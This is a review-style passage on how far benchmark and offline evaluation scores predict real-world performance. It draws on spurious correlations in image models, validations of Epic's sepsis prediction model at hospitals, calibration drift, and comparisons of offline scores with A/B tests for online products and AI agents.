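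A positive correlation does not show that the models have learned the right features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of chest X-rays in which a model meant to detect collapsed lungs had learned to recognize the chest tubes that doctors insert as treatment. The tubes are a spurious feature because they are correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but may not be elsewhere.

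Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a collapsed lung, and tubes appear in 80% of their images and 5% of the other patients' images. A model that relies only on tubes is right in 87.5% of cases. Another model uses the appearance of the lung itself and is right in 82% of cases at every hospital. At a second hospital, where tubes appear at the same rates, the tube model is still more accurate by 5.5 percentage points. At a third, where staff take all images before treatment, tubes are equally rare in both groups and the tube model is right only half the time. Testing at another hospital therefore reveals the shortcut only if the link between tubes and collapsed lungs is different there.

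Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) make this a condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, requiring that the spurious association reverse or become much weaker in the new data. They show that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between old and new accuracy. In a follow-up, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found that most of the leading benchmarks they examined still have this correlation. They conclude that these benchmarks cannot test robustness to spurious features, and according to Stanford HAI, they advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without the correlation.

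That advice rules out some benchmarks for this purpose, but a benchmark can lack the line and still be unsuitable. Random noise also removes the line on CIFAR-10, even though no shortcut is involved. A benchmark that shows the line is still useful to a buyer whose data will differ from the training data in the same way as the benchmark's data does.

A model can also have the better average score but do worse on most of the data. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. On 750 of them, model A gets 80% right and model B 78%. On the other 250, A gets 50% right and B 90%. B's overall accuracy is 81.0% and A's is 72.5%, although A does better on the larger group.

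Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups of images in existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which new images each model classified correctly, and looked for large subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the old data did worse. They then checked each subset with models not used in the search. The most extreme result came from a task of detecting whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 new images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

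Random subsets kept the positive correlation, so the reversal is not a side effect of using fewer images. But the search picks images because stronger models fail on them, and they could fail because of wrong labels as well as spurious features. If a yes-or-no label is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked as mistaken, so better models score lower on such images. Label errors could plausibly fill a subset containing 6% of the images, but are unlikely to fill one containing 77%. The subsets are also hard to recognise in practice. One group of lung conditions occurred in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the new ones, and a hospital could not use such a small difference to judge whether its own patients resemble the subset.

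### Methods built for unseen domains

If better test scores usually bring better results on new data, special training methods may add little. Domain generalisation methods train a model on several sources, such as photographs and paintings, with the aim of making it work on a new one, such as sketches. By 2020 many such methods had been published, but they had been tested under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore compared nine algorithms on seven datasets in a common framework, DomainBed. Carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled sources matched the best published results.

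Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because a team has no labelled data from the unseen source to tune on. The usual rule is to choose the settings that score best on held-out data from the training sources. As Teney and colleagues point out, this rule discards any model that does better on new data but worse on the held-out data, which could be part of the reason the methods appear equal. On WILDS, a 2021 collection of real-world shifts that includes the satellite, wildlife and tissue images, no specialised method consistently beat ordinary training either.

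The most recent large comparison adds models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with eight specialised methods across 7,402 trained networks, using the same data splits and the same procedure for choosing settings. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen source for two of the eight methods. MOOSA adds training tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, and MBCD randomly leaves out inputs during training. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target source itself.

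| Task | Ordinary training | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Faults in electric motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions in videos | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal. That fits the opinion task, where four of the eight methods did worse than ordinary training, but not the kitchens or the motors, where the best methods gained 5 and 8 points. They also stress that no method is always best. MBCD came first on the kitchens and last on the motors. But the ranking partly carried over, since MOOSA came first on three of these four tasks and second on the other. With some other combinations of inputs, MOOSA dropped to fourth.

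All the methods still scored far below the models trained on the target, by more than 21 points on the cartoon and motor tasks. A team that can label some data from the new source may gain more from doing so than from changing the method.

Pretraining on large web collections can matter more than either, but it also changes the ranking. CLIP, a 2021 model trained on images and captions from the web, scored 91.1% on the task with humans, animals and cartoons without any training on it, 20 points more than the best specialised method. On the kitchens it scored 33.0%, far below what ordinary training achieved. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web-scale training data cover so many styles of image that they may already include the test domains, so CLIP's success with cartoons may not count as success on an unseen source.

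## Clinical prediction models in use at hospitals

Hospitals that run a prediction model can store its scores alongside patients' later diagnoses, so researchers can measure how well it predicts in routine use. One of the most closely studied models is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, a US company whose patient-record software many hospitals use. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise and no single test confirms it.

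Epic's sepsis prediction model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic released version 1, a logistic regression, in 2018 and version 2, which combines many decision trees, in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

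### Version 1 outside the developer's tests

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Its precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, was 12%.

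The two tests also defined sepsis differently, so the fall in AUC does not measure distribution shift alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for version 2 on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three standard definitions of sepsis.

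An earlier test that also used billing codes gave a more favourable result. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, found an AUC of 0.73 and a precision of 44% at five Colorado hospitals. But 18% of the stays there had a sepsis code, while 7% of the Michigan stays involved sepsis. At Michigan's prevalence, the Colorado error rates would have given a precision of about 20%, so prevalence alone could explain most of the difference between 44% in Colorado and 12% in Michigan.

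In the Colorado study, the score also reached the alert threshold late, a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so part of its success came from detecting infections that doctors were already treating. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which version 1 had an AUC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers excluded predictions made after there was evidence that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

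This is a shortcut like the chest tubes in the X-ray example, but it is not leakage, because the antibiotic order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. But a warning is most useful before anyone has ordered antibiotics. In the Michigan test, the model alerted staff to only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 7%, in which the patient had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic disputed the Michigan study. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company recommended a higher threshold for doctors and nurses to reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have lowered recall below 33%, and it cannot change the AUC.

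### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, using the scores it produced in routine care. All four had adjusted the model to their own past patients before switching it on. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
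|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were not too optimistic overall. But they were still poor predictors of the threshold or number of false alarms at any one site. At Michigan, about seven in eight flagged visits did not involve sepsis.

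The sites' AUCs may differ largely because their patients do. Many emergency department visits end with the patient going home the same day, and a model can easily rank these patients below someone who is seriously ill. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up three quarters of the sepsis cases. MetroHealth, with the highest AUC, had a median visit of about five hours, compared with almost a day at Michigan. Version 1 showed a similar pattern across nine hospitals, doing worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

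The 60% recall also omits patients who developed sepsis early. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of cases there.

Version 2 depends less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture (a test for microbes), AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found that removing predictions made after the first lactate order lowered AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, while removing those made after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference. As Yang and colleagues point out, such cut-offs also change which patients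 and predictions remain, so the drop in AUC does not measure how much the model relied on the orders.

On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, lower than version 2's at every site. The comparison may slightly favour version 2, because staff saw its alerts but not version 1's. Those alerts could have influenced which patients had the tests and treatments that count towards a sepsis diagnosis.

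### One model with two AUCs

A patient who stays for a week gets hundreds of scores. Researchers can evaluate the model once per stay or once per prediction, and the results can differ greatly. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 both ways on 31,951 stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis, at three hospitals near Boston.

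The evaluation per stay used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score during the whole stay. AUC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 precision was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one. The evaluation per prediction covered every hour of every stay from the second hour onwards. It used the highest score from the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would follow within the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62 and precision was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

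This can happen with no change in the data. Suppose ten patients get a score every eight hours, and the alert threshold is 25. One patient scores 40 twenty times in a row and develops sepsis after the last score. The other nine go home without sepsis after two scores each. Eight of them score 10 both times, and the ninth scores 50 and then 10.

| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Followed by sepsis | 1 | 1 |
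| Not followed by sepsis | 9 | 37 |
| Alerts | 2 | 21 |
| Correct alerts | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 50% | 5% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The AUC per stay is 8/9 because the sepsis patient's 40 is higher than the highest scores of eight of the other nine patients. In the evaluation per prediction, only the last 40 counts as a positive. It is higher than 17 scores of 10, lower than the 50 and equal to the same patient's 19 earlier scores. With ties counting half, the AUC is 26.5/37. The model identifies the right patient but doesn't predict when sepsis will begin. The evaluation per stay hides this because it discards the 19 earlier alerts.

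The gap is sometimes smaller. Dutta and colleagues, who trained version 2 on their own hospitals' data, found an AUC of 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's standard version and also calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay, then averaged them. A single AUC for all predictions is higher if the model gives higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins. Averaging the hourly AUCs removes this effect.

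The more relevant figure depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, an early alert is still useful, so precision per stay is more relevant. If each alert interrupts a nurse, the workload depends on the number of alerts. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for this reason, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

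### What a new hospital can expect

The Epic results come from only a few health systems. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUC of 0.913 across settings, with a 95% confidence interval for that average from 0.887 to 0.933. The 95% prediction interval for the AUC in a single new setting is wider, from 0.660 to 0.983.

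The calculation uses log-odds, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), to keep the limits between 0 and 1. The average is 2.35 on this scale, with a standard error of about 0.14, and the variance between studies, τ², is 0.665. The prediction interval is

2.35 ± 2.04 · √(0.665 + 0.14²)

Further studies would reduce the standard error but not the differences between settings, which account for almost all of the width.

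Even this wide interval may overstate how well a model will perform at a hospital that buys it. All but three of the studies were retrospective, and where a study tested several models, the review could use the best-performing one. Fourteen studies used public datasets, and several of these used the same ones, but keeping only one study per dataset family hardly changed the interval. Version 1's AUC of 0.63 at Michigan is below the interval's lower limit.

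### Calibration drift

The review also shows that little is known about whether sepsis models give accurate probabilities. According to the review, 23 of the 34 studies reported neither calibration nor alert thresholds. Calibration matters over time because predicted risks can become wrong while AUC stays the same.

Researchers usually check calibration on later patients by fitting

log-odds of actual risk = a + b · (log-odds of predicted risk)

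A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1. According to *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a change in the intercept alone means that the general level of risk has changed but the model still weights its inputs correctly. A change in the slope means that those weights no longer apply.

*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* is a clear example of a changed intercept. On more recent COPD patients, the model had an AUC of 0.793, similar to its results in other settings, and a slope of 0.994. But the intercept was 0.283, so the actual odds were a third higher than predicted. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 25%. Adding 0.283 to every patient's log-odds would correct this without changing how patients rank by risk, but a hospital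 needs recent outcomes to estimate this correction.

Other models have drifted less, or by an amount that is hard to establish. In *Admission Laboratory-Based Prediction of Six-Month Mortality After COVID-19 Hospitalization*, a model tested on later patients had an AUC of 0.908, a calibration intercept of −0.087 and a calibration slope of 0.893, so its predicted risks were slightly too high on average and somewhat too extreme. In *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, the average predicted risk of death from a heart infection among 123 later patients was 27.3% and the observed risk was 34.7%, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

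Poor calibration in later patients can have causes other than drift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports an AUC of 0.88 on 152 later patients, with a calibration slope of 0.58 and an intercept of −1.23, which means the predictions were too high on average. The share of patients with severe thirst had only fallen from 55% to 51%, and the model's inputs had not changed significantly. Such a small shift could hardly have made an initially accurate average prediction so much too high, so the model was probably miscalibrated from the start. A calibration check on unseen patients from the original period would have revealed this.

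Dutta and colleagues calculated version 2's AUC every week to check for drift and found none. But their study lasted less than six months, and a weekly AUC would not reveal a change in calibration.

### When predictions change the outcome

When doctors act on a model's alerts, they affect the records that researchers later use to evaluate it. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop sepsis unless they are treated early. At each hospital, a model flags 120 patients, including 60 of those 100. Doctors at the first hospital don't see the alerts. Doctors at the second treat every flagged patient and prevent 30 of the 60 sepsis cases.

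| | Silent model | Alerts lead to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 60 of 120 | 30 of 120 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 40 of 880 | 40 of 880 |
| Precision | 50% | 25% |
| Recall | 60% | 43% |
| Total cases of sepsis | 100 | 70 |

The model has the same skill in both hospitals and prevents 30 cases in the second, where its precision and recall look worse.

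Retraining on the second hospital's records can turn this apparent failure into a real one. In those records, patients like those the model flags have a 25% risk of sepsis. If the hospital alerts doctors only when the risk is above 40%, the retrained model no longer flags these patients. Doctors then stop treating them early, and cases rise back to 100. Adding treatment as a model input is not enough to solve the problem, because if every flagged patient is treated, the records contain no information about what would have happened without treatment.

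Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order these for a patient with failing organs but no infection, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it limited, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2 and all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1. The stable rates are weak evidence, since the alerts could have prevented some cases and led to extra diagnoses, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The silent tests by Dutta and colleagues and by Tuttle and colleagues are more reassuring. Staff did not see version 2's scores, so its alerts could not have affected the diagnoses, yet the AUCs per stay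 were 0.89 and 0.86, within the range that Wong and colleagues found with the alerts switched on.

### Do benchmarks show clinical readiness?

None of these AUCs measures whether patients do better when a hospital uses the model. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that evaluators of the Epic model should compare clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together to see whether its alerts added anything to what clinicians were already doing.

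*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks are useful for finding promising models but should never be used to justify deploying one. According to the paper, many health AI systems with high retrospective accuracy have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have helped patients. It calls for more prospective studies, which follow patients from the time the model is in use.

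In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) agree that benchmarks are not sufficient but argue that better ones could close part of the gap. They reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models to diagnose a patient in a written scenario. When given the full case description by doctors, the models named a correct condition 95% of the time. People using the models did so 34% of the time, no better than people without them.

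| Test condition | Correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' case descriptions | 95% | |
| Questions written by patients | 83% | 12 points |
| Conversations instead of single questions | 64% | 19 points |
| Decisions by real users in the trial | 34% | 30 points |

A benchmark could reproduce the conditions behind the first two drops, which total 31 points. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 points to how people use the models' answers, and measuring that requires a study with real users. But those 30 points are what remained after the first two drops, so they include the effect of anything else that differed between the trial and the benchmark. The language models in the trial are no longer current, and newer ones might lose fewer points at any of these steps.

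The history of the Epic model supports a limited role for retrospective tests. The Michigan test, which used past records, was enough to show that version 1 was weak, and a hospital could have run a similar test before switching on the alerts. Using only predictions made before doctors began to plan treatment, version 1 ranked patients no better than chance, so no way of organising staff could have made it useful.

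A good retrospective score is weak evidence that a model will help, and small differences in AUC are a poor basis for choosing between models. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used records from 85,160 visits to eight New York hospitals to simulate sepsis alerts when staff have limited time. In some conditions, the model with the higher AUC gave worse results for the system as a whole. This can happen because AUC measures how well a model ranks all patients, while staff with little time can respond only to those with the highest scores.

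Evidence about patients' outcomes is harder to obtain. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis warning system, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients. But response times were not randomized. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients with obvious symptoms, or on wards with more staff, so the study does not show how much of the difference in mortality was due to the alerts.

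## Offline scores and results in use: online products and AI agents

Companies that run websites can assign users at random, which the TREWS researchers could not do with clinicians' response times. A randomised online test, or A/B test, gives some users the current version of a product and others a changed version. If the two groups' results differ by more than chance allows, the change caused the difference. A company that runs many such tests can compare each change's A/B result with its offline score, which the company calculates from stored data or test prompts before any user sees the change.

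### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

*Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) reports that the travel website Booking.com had tested hundreds of models in randomised experiments by 2018. A year later the same three researchers published lessons from 150 of them. The 2019 paper includes 23 comparisons between a model that had already proved its value in a trial and a newer model meant to replace it. The offline measure was AUC for classifiers and, for models that order a list, mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item). The online measure was a business result such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who book.

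The correlation between offline and online gains was −0.1, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*. With 23 comparisons, the 90% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one. The result is also of little use for judging the value of having a model at all, because the comparisons covered only refinements to models that already worked. Every family of models had brought in business, according to a blog summary of the paper, *150 successful machine learning models*.

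The researchers suggest several reasons why a better model might not increase bookings. Some models may already have captured most of the available value. As models improve, their predictions also match more often, so fewer users see any difference. In the slides *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, Motohashi (2019) gives an example in which the current model is right for 80% of users. A new model corrects half of the errors but makes new ones for 5% of users, so it is right for 85%. The two models differ for only 15% of users, and the new one is worse for a third of those.

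A model can also improve at the wrong task. One Booking.com model learned to get clicks by recommending hotels very similar to the one the user was looking at. Users clicked to compare the hotels, but were overwhelmed by the number of similar options and booked less. Very accurate predictions may also have unsettled some users. When Booking.com deliberately made its service about 30% slower, conversion fell by about 0.5%, so the delay from a larger model could offset the benefit of its better offline performance. The 23 comparisons cannot show which of these explanations mattered most.

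### When past tests can replace the next one

A/B tests take time and use up traffic, so product teams would like to release some changes based on offline scores alone. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when this is safe. The offline score can replace an A/B test only if the true effects of past changes on the score have predicted their true effects on the online outcome, and if the next change is comparable to those past changes. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy, a term from medicine, where a drug's effect on a biomarker may or may not predict its effect on survival.

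Teams usually validate an offline test in other ways, by checking that an automated judge agrees with human raters on individual answers, or that a benchmark ranks models in the same order as users do. A test can pass both checks and still be useless for deciding on the next change. For example, a judge may identify correct answers perfectly, while the company's recent changes have made answers more correct but slower, and users have left.

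The decision rule has three outcomes. The team ships a change if the probability that its online effect is zero or negative is at most α, drops it if the probability of a positive effect is at most α, and otherwise runs an A/B test. To calculate these probabilities, Schultzberg assumes that the two effects follow a joint bell curve across changes. Let μ_S and V_S be the mean and variance of the true offline effects, μ_Y and V_Y those of the true online effects, and c the covariance between them. Let σ² be the variance of the measurement error in the new change's offline gain x. The expected online effect m and its remaining variance v are then

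m = μ_Y + c(x − μ_S)/(V_S + σ²)

v = V_Y − c²/(V_S + σ²)

and the probability of a zero or negative effect is Φ(−m/√v).

In Schultzberg's running example, a company is improving a customer-support agent. The offline score is the share of test tickets that the agent resolves, and the online outcome is the share of real customers whose problem stays resolved for a week. Effects are in percentage points, with μ_S = 0.5, V_S = 4, μ_Y = 0.05, V_Y = 0.09 and σ² = 1. The true effects have a correlation of 0.77, so c is 0.465. With α = 10%, the rule gives these decisions:

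| Offline gain | Expected online gain | Probability of no gain or a loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Drop |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% | Test |
| 4 | 0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The company can ship changes that gain at least 2.94 points and drop those that lose at least 3.02 without an A/B test. Only 14% of changes can be shipped this way and 6% dropped, so four in five still need a test even though the correlation is high.

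A company has to estimate these quantities from past tests, and noise in those tests makes the relationship look weaker than it is. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between changes. The observed squared correlation equals the true one multiplied by the reliabilities of both measures. In the example, reliability is 0.8 offline and 0.5 online, so a true squared correlation of 0.6 shows up as 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement variances. Noise may also have weakened the correlation Booking.com found. If its measurements were as noisy as those in the example, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.25, which is just inside the interval around its result.

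The estimates also need many past tests. In simulations, the share of shipped changes that were useless or harmful was, on average, below the 5% target. But one in five simulated companies with 100 past changes had a rule that exceeded the target, compared with 6% of those with 400.

More test prompts reduce noise but do not correct a biased judge. Suppose a language model judges the support agent's answers and correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. A new version of the agent raises the share of tickets resolved from 63% to 65%. If the judge is equally accurate for both versions, the measured gain is 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points. If it correctly labels only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, the measured gain falls by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The expected result is then a loss of 0.25 points, however many prompts the test uses.

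Mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation between offline scores and online outcomes that is useless within each kind. Suppose model upgrades raise both the offline score and the online outcome substantially, while prompt edits barely affect either. The gains in the two measures will be strongly correlated across all changes, even if the offline score doesn't predict which prompt edits work. Schultzberg constructs a case with a squared correlation of 0.81 overall and zero within each of two groups. If a company bases its rule on all the changes and then applies it to the weaker group, 10.6% of the changes it ships do no good or do harm, against a target of 5%.

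Once the company starts using the rule, it no longer learns the online effects of changes it ships without a test. If large offline gains stop leading to more resolved tickets, the remaining A/B tests may not show it, because they cover only changes with moderate scores. Schultzberg therefore recommends A/B testing a random share of the changes that the rule would ship without a test.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was the click rate. After correction for noise, the squared correlation was 0.023. Under the rule, skipping an A/B test would have required a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline still needed a test. The weak correlation is not surprising, because Schultzberg chose a judge that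 measured something other than what attracts clicks. The example is useful mainly because it shows that the rule leads to A/B tests when the offline score is uninformative.

### Predicting tests of a conversational assistant

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta, 2026) checks an offline score against A/B tests of a conversational assistant. The researchers had each new version continue 4,832 stored conversations. A classifier predicted from each reply whether a user would start another session within six hours. The raw score is the difference between the new version's average prediction and the current version's.

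A combined score adds three other features known before the test, including whether the new version's underlying model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier. Li and colleagues fitted the combined score to past A/B tests and then applied it unchanged to later ones, so their study is a temporal validation in which each record is a comparison from a whole experiment. Each score predicted a direction only when its margin of error excluded zero.

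The main results cover 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests. A prediction counts as correct only if user engagement over seven days changed significantly in the predicted direction.

| Comparison | Number | F1, raw score | F1, combined score | Wrong direction, raw | Wrong direction, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |
| Models in the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |
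| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |

The combined score predicted a direction for 75 comparisons. It was right about 58, and the other 17 had no significant online effect.

Almost all of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, the raw score predicted the wrong direction for all 22 comparisons between tiers, and the combined score got all 22 right. A version that used only the tier, with the full method's margins of error, had an F1 of 97.8% on the whole batch, compared with 77.2% for the combined score. The combined score apparently captured how users respond to a change of tier, which a team could also learn from a few past tests.

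A team editing the prompt of an existing model can therefore expect results like those for models in the same tier. For those models, about 40% of the combined score's predictions did not match a significant online effect. The combined score's advantage over the raw score was 3.7 points, with a range of 0 to 11 when Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments.

The score never gave the wrong direction, which is encouraging, but comparisons within an experiment often share a control group, so they are not independent. If the eight experiments are the independent units, finding no such error in any of them is compatible with errors in up to about 31% of experiments. When each experiment has equal weight, F1 falls from 81.1% to 63.0%, partly because the score failed on two of the three experiments that had only one comparison.

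The combined score still did better than the alternatives Meta's teams were using. On 157 comparisons from seven experiments, its F1 was 72.4%, against 46.7% for the best of five other offline evaluators. All these figures concern engagement, which is not the same as benefit to the user. People may come back within six hours because the assistant was helpful or because its first answer did not work.

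Li and colleagues also tried to make the offline test more like real use. They took 250 conversations in which the next reply seemed especially important and had a simulated user continue each one for three more turns. This gave an F1 of 79.8%, compared with 77.6% from scoring 5,000 conversations once each. But they chose the best set-up using the same data, and in a larger set of experiments the gain from simulated turns was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

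### Narrowing the field before a test

An offline score may be good enough to choose which options to test even if it cannot identify the best one. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, used such a score to choose which ads to test at Meta. They trained a ranking model on pairs of ads from past A/B tests. If the model gives two ads scores s₁ and s₂, its predicted probability that the first gets more engagement is 1/(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))). They compared ads only within the same test, because engagement also depends on the audience and the season.

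A language model then wrote variations on human-written ads, the ranking model ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write a second round. The final test had 10 human-written ads and 40 AI-written ads. It began by showing all 50 equally often, then gradually shifted traffic to the ads most likely to be the best.

The ad with the highest offline score finished 43rd of 50. But the 30 ads with the highest offline scores included five of the six that beat the best human ad. Lee and colleagues conclude that people should use such a model to pick candidates for an online test, then choose the winner from the test results.

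The ranking result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random selection of 30 of the 50 ads would include at least five of those six about 22% of the time. However, the ranking model had already influenced which ads entered the test, so differences among the remaining ads may have been harder to predict.

The best AI ad had 45.1% more engagement than the best human ad, and all of the top six were AI ads. However, there were four times as many AI ads as human ads. If the two groups had been equally good, the top six would all have been AI ads about 24% of the time. Two further experiments gave gains of 46.7% and 36.2% over the best human ad. These comparisons do not isolate the ranking model's contribution, because the gains could have come from better writing or from more attempts. The difference matters for judging the model, though it may not matter to an advertiser who wants a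 better ad.

### An agent competition with hidden tasks

Developers of AI agents often have no A/B tests to check a benchmark against, so they use hidden tasks as a substitute for deployment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition that used this design, run by IBM researchers and others, for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. All teams used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. In the planning track they changed how the agent planned its work, and in the execution track they changed how it carried out a fixed plan. Teams could see their scores on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks involving other types of equipment.

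Although 149 teams registered, only 20 had a planning entry in the hidden test and 13 had an execution entry.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |

In planning, scores fell by 11 points from the public evaluation to the hidden one, but the ranking stayed fairly similar. In execution, the average score barely changed, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The public leader's score fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6.

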